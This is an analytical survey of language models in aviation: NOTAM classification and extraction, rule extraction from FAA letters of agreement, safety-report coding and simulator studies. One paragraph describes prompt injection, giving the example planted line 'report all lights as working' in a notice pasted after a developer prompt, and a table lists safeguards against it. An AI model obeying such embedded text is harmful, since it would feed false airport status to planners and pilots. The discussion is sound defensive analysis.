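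The tool uses BERT, a 2018 language model that converts a whole passage into numbers. A final layer turns these into a score for each of 11 tags, including Runway, Lighting issues, Closure and Restriction. Despite the project's title, this is a predictive model, because it only classifies the notice. It may attach the wrong tag, but since it writes no text, it cannot add false details such as a nonexistent runway.

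The team collected 107,371 notices, labelled 8,497 by hand and kept 1,700 of those for testing. Software first spelled out the abbreviations. The team then trained BERT on the labelled notices, used it to predict tags for unlabelled ones, and trained it further on mixes of the two sets. A final round of training gave extra weight to the tags that were hard to predict.

These extra steps raised the F1 score across all tags from 0.93 to 0.96. The share of notices with every tag correct rose from 78% to 88%, which leaves about 204 of the 1,700 test notices with at least one mistake. Procedure, the weakest tag, reached an F1 of 0.91. These scores count both missed and false tags as errors, so they don't show how often someone filtering by tag would miss a closure because the model left off its tag.

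Even perfect tags would only sort the notices. From "Runway" and "Closure", a planner would know to read the Denver notice, but not which runway is closed or when it reopens. The team discussed the tool with Lufthansa Systems and EUROCONTROL and plans to build an interface, but has not yet tested the tool in operations. In its literature review, the team judges current language models too inaccurate "for safety-critical deployment without human oversight".

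### NASA's search for rules in letters of agreement

Clarke and colleagues started with 1,972 FAA documents. They removed those that weren't letters or contained no procedures, then split the remaining 1,237 into 23,911 lines. They used ordinary software to recognise the building blocks of a rule from long lists of facility names and patterns such as a number followed by "feet". On a check of 500 lines, the software had a precision of 98.8% and a recall of 99.2%.

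Those figures, including the 99%, cover only the labelling of names and quantities, not the capture of whole rules. The software missed the altitude in "Aircraft arriving at 12,000" because the phrase has no unit. An early version also mistook CIC (controller in charge) for Chico Municipal Airport. To capture whole rules, the researchers wrote sentence templates with gaps for the names and numbers. At the time of the paper, the templates covered only about 5.5% to 10% of the estimated flight constraints.

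Nielsen, Clarke and Kalyanam (2024), in *Towards an Aviation Large Language Model by Fine-tuning and Evaluating Transformers*, tested whether a language model could help find the rules in letters of agreement. They continued training RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on text from these letters. The full training set had 29,904 text sections from 7,497 letters, and a subset of 7,057 sections came only from letters that involved an en route center. A simple classifier then used RoBERTa's output to do two tasks on separate letters from the Dallas–Fort Worth area, recognising letters signed only by public bodies and recognising lines that restrict a flight's path.

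| Model | Letters, F1 | Letters, accuracy | Lines, F1 | Lines, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without extra training | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Smaller set, settings A | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Smaller set, settings B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Full set | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The large jump from 0.74 to 0.91 on lines rests on thin evidence. The test used a tenth of 499 labelled lines, or about 50, of which perhaps 13 contained a restriction. The accuracy gain from 0.82 to 0.94 therefore amounts to about six lines. The researchers also tried 25 combinations of settings on each training set and chose the best ones using the same tasks on which they report results, which biases those results upward. The abstract gives more cautious F1 gains of 4 to 8 points, which match the model trained on the full set and are safer to quote.

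RoBERTa does not write text either. Nielsen and colleagues left GPT models for future work. NASA's *Digital Information Platform Technical Papers* lists a July 2025 study in which Kathleen Ge and William Coupe develop an aviation-focused LLM, so the agency has continued to work on language models.

### Generative models that fill in the fields

Generative models can attempt the steps that tagging does not cover. In *NOTAM-Evolve*, the model reads a notice and a set of rules, then writes a record with fields such as the airport, runway and affected aircraft. For the Denver notice, it produces separate records for runways 17L and 35R, each marking the runway as closed to take-offs and landings.

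That output follows the instructions but could still mislead a planner. 17L and 35R are the two directions of a single runway, but the model's printed reasoning refers to "both runways". Software that counted the records could subtract two runways from Denver's capacity instead of one. The records also lack start and end times, which ordinary software would have to copy from lines B and C.

Liu and colleagues built a dataset of 10,000 notices labelled by flight dispatchers and counted an answer as correct only if every field matched. They trained a small model, partly on its own earlier answers, and its average score rose from 45.8% to 76.2%. GPT-4o scored 78.5% and DeepSeek-R1 82.8%. The best system in this test made a mistake in about one notice in six, though newer models may well do better.

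Notices are hard to interpret partly because they leave things out. One notice closed Choiseul Bay airport without mentioning its runway. Liu and colleagues warn that a system with no airport data may record the airport as closed but omit the runway, so a search for closed runways would miss it. Their system looks up the airport's runways and adds the missing one. It also rewrites each notice in five ways and takes the most common answer. Without this rewriting step, average accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

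In *Knots*, the same team (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) compared five generative models on 12,347 notices and reported that scores depended heavily on the subject. With five worked examples in the prompt, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached an F1 of 96.3% on landing aids but only 77.4% on airspace. Airspace notices are much longer and require the model to follow more rules. They also matter for traffic flows, because closing a block of airspace can force many flights onto other routes. Hand-written text patterns scored only about 36% in every category.

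*Knots* also shows the trade-off between precision and recall. Liu and colleagues used several AI agents to find useful information that the standard fields didn't cover, such as snow on a runway. The first stage had a recall of 96% and a precision of 84%. In a second stage, the agents criticised and merged the findings, which lowered recall to 93% and raised precision to 92%. Liu and colleagues count this as an improvement because F1 rose from 89% to 92%. It probably is for their purpose, which is building a dataset offline. But the share of missed items rose from 4% to 7%, and a traffic manager might prefer the first stage's output despite its extra false positives.

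Generative AI can also translate NOTAMs into everyday English. *Semantics-aware prompting for translating NOtices To AirMen* combines aviation rules with contextual information in the prompt to make such translations more accurate. Everyday English is easier for people to read than a record of fields, but harder for software to check.

### Summaries for pilots, structured notices from providers

Commercial products already write such summaries. According to AVweb's *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs* (2026), the flight-planning company Jeppesen ForeFlight announced in July 2026 that its app would show a plain-language version as the main text of each notice. Several AI models handle different types of NOTAM, and automated checks assess each translation before it appears. AvBrief's *Jeppesen ForeFlight Adds AI-Decoded NOTAMs Feature* adds that pilots can prioritise notices for a particular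 trip. The Weather Company offers airline dispatchers a similar service. In AviationPros' *The Weather Company Debuts Smart NOTAMs to Save Time in the Cockpit*, the company's vice president Ravi Vanmali describes it as smarter and safer. These are vendors' descriptions. Ranking also has the recall problem, because a relevant notice at the bottom of the list may go unread.

Public examples of air navigation service providers using generative models on live NOTAMs are hard to find. Some providers are working on the structure of the notices instead. EANS, the Estonian provider, now issues digital NOTAMs for set types of event, such as a runway closure or a new obstacle. Airlines and other users can subscribe to the types they need. The US FAA's new NOTAM Management Service began sending notices to early adopters on 29 September 2025. CAPA's *US FAA implements phase one of NOTAM system overhaul*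 describes the service as a cloud platform for exchanging data in near real time.

If the person who closes a runway also fills in the notice's structured data fields, nobody needs a model to infer their contents later. This weakens the case for using LLMs on routine closures. Structured entry helps much less with unusual notices whose meaning is in the free text, and it does not help with the thousands of existing letters of agreement.

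### Old text, lost conditions and planted instructions

A model can read a document correctly and still give a wrong answer because the document is out of date. NOTAMs can replace or cancel earlier ones, and facilities revise their letters. If the old version is still in the document store, retrieval may fetch it and the model may summarise it faithfully. A link to the source won't expose the problem, because the linked passage contains the rule the model summarised. Reference data also goes out of date. Liu and colleagues point out in *NOTAM-Evolve* that an airport's list of runways must match the period when the notice applies.

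Software can easily reverse the meaning of a notice or letter by missing one word. The runway prompt in *NOTAM-Evolve* lists "CLOSURE" as a sign that a runway is closed and "CANCELLED CLOSURE" as a sign that it is open, so a system that misses "CANCELLED" would treat an open runway as closed. Splitting a letter of agreement into separate cases creates a similar risk. In the NASA example, "The ARTCC must route arrivals" appears above a list of cases. If that line said "must not", software that read each case alone would miss the "not". Clarke and colleagues guarded against this by copying the line into each case when people checked the data.

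Their templates could still lose conditions. One template reads "Arrivals landing at [AERODROME] must use [FIX] STAR", where STAR means a standard arrival route. The sample rule it covers applies only to San Francisco arrivals requesting 10,000 feet or higher, but the template has no field for altitude, so the rule would apply to every San Francisco arrival. The researchers planned to add such conditions as optional fields.

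Times can mislead even when the model copies every digit correctly. A planner who takes the Denver times as local would expect the runway to close seven hours later than it does. A notice can also cover a whole month while closing the runway only at night, and a record with just the first and last dates would show it closed day and night. In *Knots*, Liu and colleagues tried to correct persistent errors, including wrong end times, with a second prompt that included a reminder that a permanent change, marked PERM, has no end time. The second pass fixed some fields but occasionally replaced correct values with wrong ones.

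A model might also treat text in a document as an instruction. Researchers in other fields have shown that LLMs sometimes follow commands hidden in emails or web pages they are supposed to summarise, an attack known as prompt injection. The runway lighting prompt in *Knots* pastes the notice directly after the developers' instructions, so a line such as "report all lights as working" could in principle influence the answer. For NOTAMs, this risk is inferred from those other fields rather than from a documented aviation case. An attacker would also have to get the text past the office that issues the notice, which is harder than publishing a web page. The model may be more likely to misread an ordinary notice than a malicious one, since notices are full of genuine commands to pilots.

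No single safeguard covers all these failures:

| Failure | Safeguard | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The text is out of date | Software checks the notice number, or the letter's revision date, against the current official list | The list itself is late |
| A "not", an exception or an altitude limit disappears | Each value has a link to its source passage, including the lines above it | The planner doesn't open the link |
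| A time is missing or impossible | A format check requires UTC, an end after the start, and a blank end only for permanent changes | The time is valid but wrong |
| A summary or filter omits something important | The original notices stay on display, including those the model ranked low | The planner has no time to read them |
| The model obeys text in a notice | Software accepts only the expected fields and gives the model no power to change the plan | The model enters a false value in a permitted field |

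The wording of the fourth safeguard matters because a display can make the original available without showing it beside the summary. ForeFlight's design, for example, shows the summary first, and the pilot expands it to see the original. With the same layout, a traffic manager would have to suspect an omission before looking for it. Showing both texts side by side takes up more of the screen, but it lets the traffic manager see a runway or time that the summary left out.

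## Finding patterns in aviation safety reports

Controllers and pilots write safety reports after something has gone wrong, and analysts read thousands of them to find recurring hazards. A language model could read far more reports than they can. Traffic managers use notices and letters of agreement to plan the day ahead, but nobody acts immediately on a single coded safety report, so a coding mistake can go unnoticed in a database for years.

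### From a narrative to a coded record

Some reports are compulsory, such as the European reports of overloaded sectors, and others are voluntary. In the United States, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, controllers, crew members and other aviation staff. The reporter describes the event in free text. NASA's analysts remove names, sometimes phone the reporter with questions, and code the event by choosing values from fixed lists for details such as the weather, the phase of flight, the human factors and the result.

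The codes let analysts count and filter the reports. An analyst can't read the whole archive, but can filter it on two fields to find every night-time event in which a pilot and a controller misunderstood each other. If the same taxiway crossing turns up thirty times, the FAA can change the markings, the taxi route or the wording of the clearance. Repeated reports about one sector may lead airspace planners to redraw it. The counts need careful interpretation because people choose whether to report. A jump can come from a new hazard or from a staff briefing that encouraged people to file.

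*Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample record whose codes and narrative do not match. The codes describe a cargo flight climbing at night in icing conditions, with a failed flight control computer and a communication breakdown. In the narrative, a crew approaching to land gets a warning about the wing slats, declares an emergency and lands. The narrative does not mention ice, the computer or a misunderstanding. It ends with two earlier maintenance log entries about the same problem, which none of the printed codes captures. The mismatch may have arisen when the researchers put the example together rather than in NASA's coding. Either way, someone who saw only the codes would look into the weather and miss the maintenance history.

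### The FAA's true-or-false prototype

The FAA wants to go beyond single codes and place each incident on a risk model. It describes a prototype in ICAO's *Leveraging Generative Pre-Trained Large Language Models to Support Data-Informed Safety Decision Making* (2024), which the United States presented to ICAO's safety group for Asia and the Pacific in Bangkok that November. The model is a branching diagram of precursors, which are deviations that can lead to an accident, and barriers, which can stop them. For a runway incursion, the precursor might be an aircraft crossing a stop line without clearance. The barriers might be a controller who notices, an alarm in the tower and a second crew that brakes in time.

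Experts used to do this mapping by reading the reports, and the FAA says it rarely had the money or staff to cover the thousands of reports. For the prototype, its researchers wrote true-or-false statements for every precursor and barrier. One statement for the incursion might be "An aircraft entered the runway without a clearance". Software gives the LLM the report and one statement at a time, uses each answer to choose the next branch, and stores the model's written justification. Once many reports are mapped onto the same diagram, analysts can count which precursors are common and which barriers fail most often.

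This design leaves the model little room to invent things, since only the true-or-false answers affect the counts. It is still a generative model, though, and it writes its justifications as free text. The FAA also wants the process to give the same result every time for the same report, but consistent results can still be wrong, because a model that misinterprets a statement will do so in every report.

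FAA researchers found one such misunderstanding when LLMs treated aircraft on a runway as "vehicles on the runway" and the people inside them as "people on the runway". Both readings are literally correct but useless for safety work, because a stray truck and a stray airliner call for different remedies. The researchers had to reword the statements.

Reports that leave something out are harder to classify. The FAA warns that the LLM may make assumptions about whether controllers detected an incursion if the report doesn't mention air traffic control. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 incursion reports describe what the controller did, and that the controller detected the incursion in 560 of those, a success rate of 80%. The other 300 don't mention the controller. If the model labels "A controller detected the incursion" as false for all 300, the success rate falls to 560 out of 1,000, or 56%. Controllers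 would then look much less effective as a barrier than the evidence supports, and the FAA might spend money on the wrong defence.

The obvious remedy is to allow a third answer, "not stated". Road safety researchers have the same difficulty. *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding* (2026) compares LLM coding of fatal crashes in Arkansas with the official records, and examines the models' use of "Unknown" separately. A model that answers "Unknown" too readily loses information that is in the text, so the third answer needs testing too.

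The FAA claims significant gains in efficiency and consistency over manual mapping, but the ICAO paper gives no accuracy figures or measured comparison with experts. It describes two checks. In the first, an LLM-powered tool writes synthetic reports from known paths through the risk model, and the researchers test whether the mapping tool recovers those paths. This can expose badly worded statements. But the test is easy because the synthetic reports are written to include the facts each path requires, while a tired controller filing at the end of a shift leaves some out. The test can also miss an error if both language models misinterpret a term in the same way.

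In the second check, experts review a random selection of real mappings along with the model's justifications. The FAA likes the justifications because they make the review quick, even for experts who don't know the risk model well. But a justification covers only what the model identified, so experts still have to check the original report for omissions, as they do with a summary.

### How closely models match human coders

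Better numbers come from accident reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents. Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues (2026) used 300 NTSB narratives from 2000 to 2020 in *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2*. Their human-checked reference set contains 3,763 concepts, such as hazards, human factors and consequences, and 467 links of the form "A contributes to B". They then tested how well SmolLM2, a very small open model, could extract the same concepts and links.

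The model did badly, with a best F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 32% for concepts and 7% for links. To score on a link, it had to find both ends and get the direction right. Direction matters to an analyst because a missed radio call that contributed to a late descent needs a different fix from a late descent that contributed to a missed radio call.

Nanyonga and colleagues also tried Qwen3-8B, a model with nearly five times as many parameters, on 35 of the narratives. It reached 51% for concepts and 35% for links. The sample is small and not random, because the team took the narratives in processing order. Both models are far weaker than the best current ones, so these scores are poor evidence of what an agency could achieve today. Any model is still worth testing for a gap between finding factors and linking them, because the FAA's diagram depends on the links.

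The model also had to quote the passage that supported each concept. With the prompting method that did best on this measure, 59% of the quotations appeared word for word in the narrative. A simple text search can identify the rest, but Nanyonga and colleagues stress that a genuine quotation may still not support the concept it was given for.

Some reported scores are much higher. Nanyonga and colleagues cite work by Xiang and colleagues, who reported about 95% accuracy for causes on a 50-report subset of NTSB accidents. Xiang's team checked the items the models produced against the source text. This measures precision but not recall, so causes the models missed did not lower the score.

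*Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* (2023) tests an older kind of model on ASRS reports, a classifier that assigns human-factors labels from a list of 12. Its first choice was among the analysts' labels in 67% of cases, and at least one of its first three choices was in 92%. It matched the full set of labels in only 20%. The researchers attribute this partly to low agreement among the people who labelled the data. When two experts disagree about whether a pilot was distracted or confused, a model can match at most one of them, and its mismatch with the other doesn't show that it is wrong. Before judging a model's score, an agency should therefore have two analysts code the same reports independently and measure how often they agree.

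Mascia and colleagues use ASRS for a different purpose. They have an LLM invent hazard scenarios, each with a set of codes and a narrative, so that an analyst can consider combinations of causes that nobody has listed yet. Their system links every scenario to the most similar real reports. The analyst reviews the scenarios as ideas, so a false one wastes time but doesn't distort counts of real events unless someone files it among them. A more serious limitation for air traffic work, where controllers' main task is to keep aircraft apart, is that the researchers left out all the fields about a second aircraft. They did so to shorten the prompt and because events involving two aircraft are rare.

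### Foundry at the FAA

In June 2026, reporters described a much larger FAA effort built on Foundry, a data platform from the software company Palantir. According to Politico's *Aviation officials turn to AI for combating runway issues* (2026), the agency was already using Foundry, and work had sped up over the previous five months. The Independent's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* (2026) puts the cost at nearly $4 million and describes an analysis of hundreds of thousands of records. An unnamed FAA official said the data had always existed, but in separate systems.

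FODNews, a small trade site that covers runway safety, lists surface radar, NTSB filings, weather, drone sightings and live aircraft tracking among Foundry's data sources. Foundry flags locations where the same kind of problem recurs. Analysts check each flagged location against what they know of the operation and decide whether to change a procedure, require equipment or alter an arrival rate. A safety finding that changes an arrival rate can become part of a traffic manager's plan.

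The main reported result concerns San Francisco, where in April 2026 the FAA banned parallel landings, in which two aircraft descend side by side. FODNews attributes the ban to a cluster of alerts from collision-avoidance equipment, which Foundry had linked to incorrectly applied landing procedures. The Independent refers only to unspecified safety issues. If FODNews is right, the decisive evidence was a set of automatic alerts with times and positions, which ordinary software can count without analysing any text.

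The press has encouraged the idea that Foundry is generative. Jalopnik's *FAA Announces AI Models To Fix Its Safety And Congestion Issues*, for instance, reassures readers that human review should stop the FAA from acting on hallucinations. The first-hand sources don't establish this:

- When Palantir announced a Foundry contract with the FAA in 2021, for monitoring aircraft safety after the 737 MAX returned to service, it called the product a "data analytics tool".
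- The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on data analytics, updated in April 2026, describes platforms that let safety experts build their own tools. It names neither Palantir nor any generative model.
- The US Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, sets out its aims in DOT's *Part I-AI Use Case Strategic Alignment*. It wants language processing for voluntary reports and confidential close-call narratives, but describes the FAA's established programme for sharing safety data as predictive analytics.

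The FAA's use of Foundry is therefore best described as data analysis, some of it predictive. No use of a language model has been confirmed. The FAA could add one to the platform later, for example to summarise narratives, without changing the product's name.

Unlike people reviewing a draft advisory, the analysts examine the places that Foundry flags and have no list of the places it failed to flag. According to FODNews, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that how well the system works depends on how analysts set its parameters. Officials also accept that it looks for repetition. It could not have predicted the March 2026 collision between an airliner and a fire truck at LaGuardia, which had several causes at once.

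### Mistakes that build up unseen

A wrong code in a safety database is harder to notice than a model's misreading of a runway closure, which becomes apparent when aircraft arrive at the wrong runway or the dispatcher calls to complain. The code is stored among thousands of others, and the first visible effect of the error may be that the FAA fixes one taxiway crossing and leaves a more dangerous one alone.

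Omissions are the hardest errors to notice. For example, a controller may report that she missed an incorrect readback on her sixth consecutive day of work, and the model may code only the readback. The record is then accurate but incomplete. If this happens often, the statistics will understate fatigue and weaken the case for changing the roster.

The reverse error, adding a cause that the reporter never stated, is easier to find because the added cause can be checked against the report. Language models are prone to this error because their training data includes many accident accounts that link fatigue with missed calls. An analyst may overlook it because they have learned the same association.

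Rare events can get lost in common classes because a fixed list of codes or statements covers only hazards that somebody anticipated. The AI model will assign a new hazard to the closest existing entry. The FAA's design partly addresses this by letting analysts add a branch to the risk model when several odd cases collect under the same part of it, but the analysts must first notice that the cases are odd.

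Changes to the model create false trends. Suppose 500 reports a year involve fatigue. The old version finds 400 of them (80%) and the new version finds 450 (90%). The recorded count rises by 12.5%, although the number of reports involving fatigue hasn't changed. The FAA warns that outside suppliers may change their models without notice, and recommends that organisations host a model themselves and control its version, even if it isn't the best available. An organisation that does upgrade can first run both versions on the same reports and measure the difference.

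### What a sample of 200 can find

The usual protection is to check some of the records by hand. Suppose a model has coded 10,000 reports and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. An analyst draws 200 reports at random and reads each one in full. The expected number of errors is

200 × 0.02 = 4

The result will vary by chance. About 96% of such samples contain between one and eight errors, so one analyst might estimate an error rate of 0.5% and another 4%. That is precise enough to distinguish a decent system from a very poor one.

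The sample is much worse at finding a specific fault. Suppose that ten of the 200 wrong reports describe trucks straying onto the same runway, and that the model coded them all as aircraft. The sample leaves out 9,800 of the 10,000 reports. The chance that all ten are among them is

(9,800 / 10,000) × (9,799 / 9,999) × … × (9,791 / 9,991) ≈ 0.82

The analyst has an 82% chance of seeing none of the ten. If she does see any, she will nearly always see just one, mixed in with a few unrelated errors, and will have no reason to suspect a pattern. Her chance of seeing two or more is under 2%. She would need to read about 2,600 reports to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

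So a model can be 98% accurate, pass its check, and still miss all the evidence of a local hazard. Larger random samples would help, but they take a long time to read. It is better to search the original narratives for words such as "truck" and "vehicle", whatever codes the model gave them. If 150 reports contain those words, reading all 150 takes less time than reading the random sample and finds every one of the ten that uses them. The search only helps with hazards that somebody thinks to look for, so the random check is still needed. In both checks, the analyst should code each report before looking at the model's codes, because a plausible set of codes makes it harder to notice a missing one.

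### Confidential reports in a joined database

People file voluntary reports because they trust the system to protect them. Removing names may not be enough, because anyone with tracking data can identify a flight from the airport, runway, hour and aircraft type, and anyone with the duty roster can then identify the controller. A platform that combines separate databases makes such a match easier. This risk is inferred from the design. No source describes it happening, and FODNews does not name ASRS among Foundry's data sources.

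Language models add two ways to disclose identifying details. An agency that uses an outside supplier sends the report's narrative to computers it doesn't control, which it can avoid by hosting the model itself. A model may also repeat an identifying detail in a summary that reaches more people than the original report did. DOT's plans for AI call for privacy safeguards. In the ICAO paper, the FAA urges states to let staff report without fear of blame.

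A leak would damage the data as well as the person it identifies. If controllers at one facility recognise a colleague in a summary, some of them will stop reporting. An analyst who doesn't know why that facility is sending fewer reports may then mistake the drop for an improvement in safety.

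## Language models in air traffic simulators

In a simulator, a model can do part of a controller's or pilot's job without putting a live aircraft at risk. Some researchers use models in training and experiments, for example to turn a controller's speech into commands or to take the controller's place. Others have models solve conflicts, in which aircraft will come too close unless someone acts. Keeping aircraft apart is a flight-critical function, so readers can easily conclude more about live use from high scores on that task than the tests support.

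### From a controller's voice to a simulator command

When controllers train in a simulator, other people play the pilots. These simulator pilots listen to each instruction and enter the command that makes the aircraft climb or turn. The workload is high and the job takes specialised knowledge, so software that did part of it would be useful.

*Structured Command Extraction from Air Traffic Control Communications Using Large Language Models* (Mekerishvili, 2025) is a master's thesis written at Delft University of Technology with NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. Mekerishvili tested software that turns controllers' spoken commands into structured records. The speech recogniser Whisper first transcribes what the controller said. An LLM then fills in a record with the callsign, the type of command, its value and unit, and any qualifier or condition. "KLM one two three, climb flight level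 two five zero" would become a climb command for KLM123 with the value 250. Analysts could later use the same records to study what controllers did in an experiment.

The recordings came from NLR's simulator and contained 514 instructions, about half an hour of speech. The main model, Llama 3.3, received five worked examples and, in the better prompts, a list of callsigns in the scenario. It reached an F1 score of 0.91 on human transcripts when every field had to match exactly, and 0.95 when a manual check also accepted answers with the same meaning, such as "climb" for "climb to". The two scores fell to 0.81 and 0.86 on transcripts from a version of Whisper adapted to air traffic speech, which got 14.6% of words wrong.

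These scores measure accuracy on individual fields, but a simulator pilot needs the whole instruction to be correct. The instructions had 3.6 filled fields on average. If each field had a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 17% of instructions would contain a mistake. At 14% per field, about 42% would. The true shares are probably lower because mistakes tend to fall in the same instruction, but they will still be well above 5% and 14%.

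The model made some odd mistakes, such as turning "KLM one triple nine" into KLM139 instead of KLM1999. When a controller said "KLM eight eight, correction KLM one one eight eight", it kept the withdrawn callsign. It got another instruction right except for the radio frequency, which it wrote as 123.770 instead of 123.705. Other mistakes came from the speech recogniser, which transcribed "direct RAVLO" (RAVLO is a waypoint) as "to the right hello", so the model recorded "to the right".

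Mekerishvili suggests checking callsigns and waypoints against known lists, and checking that each value occurs in the transcript. The lists would catch KLM139, which was not in the scenario, but would miss a mistake that produced another flight's callsign.

In training, a spoken readback could expose many of the remaining errors. If the software wrongly reads back "KLM123, climbing flight level 350", the controller can correct it, as with a real pilot. Speed matters for a readback, and the LLM alone took 2.6 to 3.8 seconds per instruction. Later analysis has no such check. An analyst counting conditional instructions ("climb after passing RAVLO") would get poor data, because the model scored only 0.38 on conditions by exact match and 0.62 by meaning. Those scores are rough, since the data contained just 17 conditions.

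The thesis has other limits. Mekerishvili labelled all the data alone, tested only open models, and used only area-control traffic (flights between airports) from one simulator. The results may not carry over to a control tower.

### Giving dangerous mistakes more weight

An F1 score gives a wrong frequency and a wrong altitude the same weight. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate how serious it would be to miss each kind of information. The resulting weights range from 1.0 for a callsign, runway or altitude to 0.2 for the name of the next control unit, with a condition at 0.5 and a frequency at 0.4.

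Their main score also stops correct fields from making up for a dangerous miss. If the model recognises the type of instruction, the score for that instruction comes to approximately

score = 0.00001^(weight of missed fields / weight of all fields)

For an instruction with a callsign, an altitude and a condition, the weights total 2.5. If the model gets only the altitude wrong, an ordinary weighted average is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.60, while the new score is 0.00001^(1.0 / 2.5) = 0.01. If it misses only the condition, the average is 0.80 and the new score is 0.10.

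On 500 transmissions from American and European air traffic control, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.737 and a consequence-weighted score of 0.541. The second score is lower because one serious miss greatly lowers the score for the whole instruction. The weights themselves don't explain the drop, since GPT-5.4 scored 0.774 with the same weights and an ordinary average, slightly above its F1. It got every required part right in only 44% of the transmissions.

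The score of 0.541 depends on the chosen constant, 0.00001, and is not a probability of safe operation. A larger constant would raise every score, although Chang and colleagues report that the main rankings stay the same when they vary it. Better support for the new score comes from controllers who rated 200 model outputs for acceptability. Their ratings correlated more strongly with the new score (0.68) than with F1 (0.44).

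Some of the low scores also reflect formatting, because models often put a heading inside a neighbouring field, where a person would still find it. A prompt with rules and examples raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.487 to 0.707. Small models that the team trained on the task scored between 0.65 and 0.70, higher than any large model prompted without examples.

In a second test, models rated the risk of 1,000 pilot readbacks written by the researchers, some correct and some with a planted error. GPT-4o-mini rated the risk too low in 45.9% of cases and qwen-plus in 4.9%, although the two scored almost the same at extracting instructions. A good extraction score therefore doesn't show that a model can identify which mistakes matter. Errors were far more frequent in the test than in real readbacks, and Chang and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate error rates on the radio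 or readiness for deployment. They want independent cross-checks, human review, monitoring during use and models that can decline to answer.

Several of the same researchers had published a less favourable result a few months earlier. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (Chang, Guleria and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 ground-control transmissions from Singapore's Changi Airport. With clean transcripts, the best model got the action and all its critical details right in 42% of transmissions. GPT-4o-mini scored 16% on the same transcripts and 0% on the text from each of five speech recognisers.

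Mekerishvili's scores fell much less than those in the Changi test when a speech recogniser replaced the human transcript. The Delft system had worked examples, a list of callsigns and a recogniser adapted to air traffic speech, none of which the Changi test gave its models. The two tests also differ in airport, model and scoring, so they can't show how much each advantage contributed. They do show that accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to accuracy on speech.

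### Small models that set up traffic and play the controller

Researchers also need simulated traffic and someone to control it. *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, by Xue, Verma and colleagues, describes a NASA project that uses small language models for both, working with the open-source air traffic simulator BlueSky.

The first model translates plain English into BlueSky commands. If a user asks for a Boeing 777 at 50 degrees north and 66 degrees west, the system should write a command that creates it. The system retrieves the relevant part of BlueSky's manual, picks the command in one step and fills in the values in another. It got 71% of the commands right, compared with 43% when the same model did everything in one step. The researchers left out an optional checking step to make the tests faster.

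BlueSky can reject a command that doesn't exist, and the design feeds such errors back to the model. A valid command with a wrong number is harder to catch. If the model drops the minus sign from a western longitude, the Boeing appears over Kazakhstan instead of eastern Canada. A researcher will probably notice that on the map, but might miss an aircraft that is 2,000 feet too high.

Other models write whole traffic scenarios. In one test in *AirTrafficGen* (2025), the ideal result is traffic in which no two aircraft interact. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved this at four of five scenario lengths, while random traffic produced an average of 1.2 to 1.8 interacting pairs. Software can count these pairs, so an instructor doesn't have to trust the model's description of the scenario. The ChatATC team's training tool also writes the correct response to a disruption, which has no such simple check.

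NASA's second model, GPT-2, takes the controller's role. It was released in 2019 and is tiny by current standards. In each test, one aircraft must reach a waypoint while avoiding five others on a two-dimensional map. The software describes distances, directions and speeds in a prompt, and GPT-2 picks one of five turns, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right. It writes no other text, so it works much like a predictive model.

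Xue and colleagues trained GPT-2 by trial and error. It lost points for coming too close to another aircraft and for turning or straying more than necessary. They then ran 1,000 test episodes for each system:

| System | Reached the waypoint safely |
|---|---|
| Untrained neural network (in effect, random turns) | 64.3% |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 65.9% |
| Trained GPT-2 | 94.8% |
| Trained neural network | 96.1% |

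GPT-2's 94.8% success rate is less impressive given that random turns succeed in almost two-thirds of episodes, but training did remove most of its failures. The paper's abstract appears to give 96.1% as the language model's success rate, but that is the plain neural network's rate. The plain network has about 12,000 trainable parameters, compared with more than seven million trained in GPT-2, and it made fewer unnecessary turns. GPT-2 got worse when trained for too long.

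Xue and colleagues intend these stand-ins for simulation, training and early trials of new ideas, and say that they should not replace certified controllers.

### What a simulated controller can show about a real one

Trials with real controllers are slow and expensive. A language model standing in for the controller can run a thousand episodes overnight and expose software faults, missing data or traffic patterns that need a closer look, but these runs don't show whether a person would cope. In the NASA tests, ordinary software detected each conflict before calling GPT-2. A real controller has to notice the conflict among all the pairs of aircraft on the screen, and that part of the job gets harder when a sector is overloaded. GPT-2 also never gets tired or distracted, so a plan could pass a trial that relied on it and still exhaust a person.

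Xue and colleagues measured whether GPT-2 succeeded, but report no test of whether it acted like a human controller. Such a test would require giving GPT-2 and controllers the same traffic and comparing which aircraft they moved, how early they acted and what mistakes they made. A model that succeeds as often as controllers but fails in different situations would give misleading results if it replaced them in a study of human error.

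In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller for a Cessna flight over the San Francisco Bay area. Each model received the pilot's actual transmissions one at a time over 36 turns and replied to them. The experiment covers radio replies and doesn't test whether a model can resolve a conflict, so sounding like a controller doesn't guarantee that it can.

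GPT-5.5 graded a selection of the replies from 1 to 5. They averaged about 4.1 for handling callsigns and for brevity, but only 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert who marked 180 of the replies gave correctness 3.79, compared with 2.89 from GPT-5.5 on the same replies. Both scored correctness lowest, but the expert could see GPT-5.5's marks, which may partly explain the agreement.

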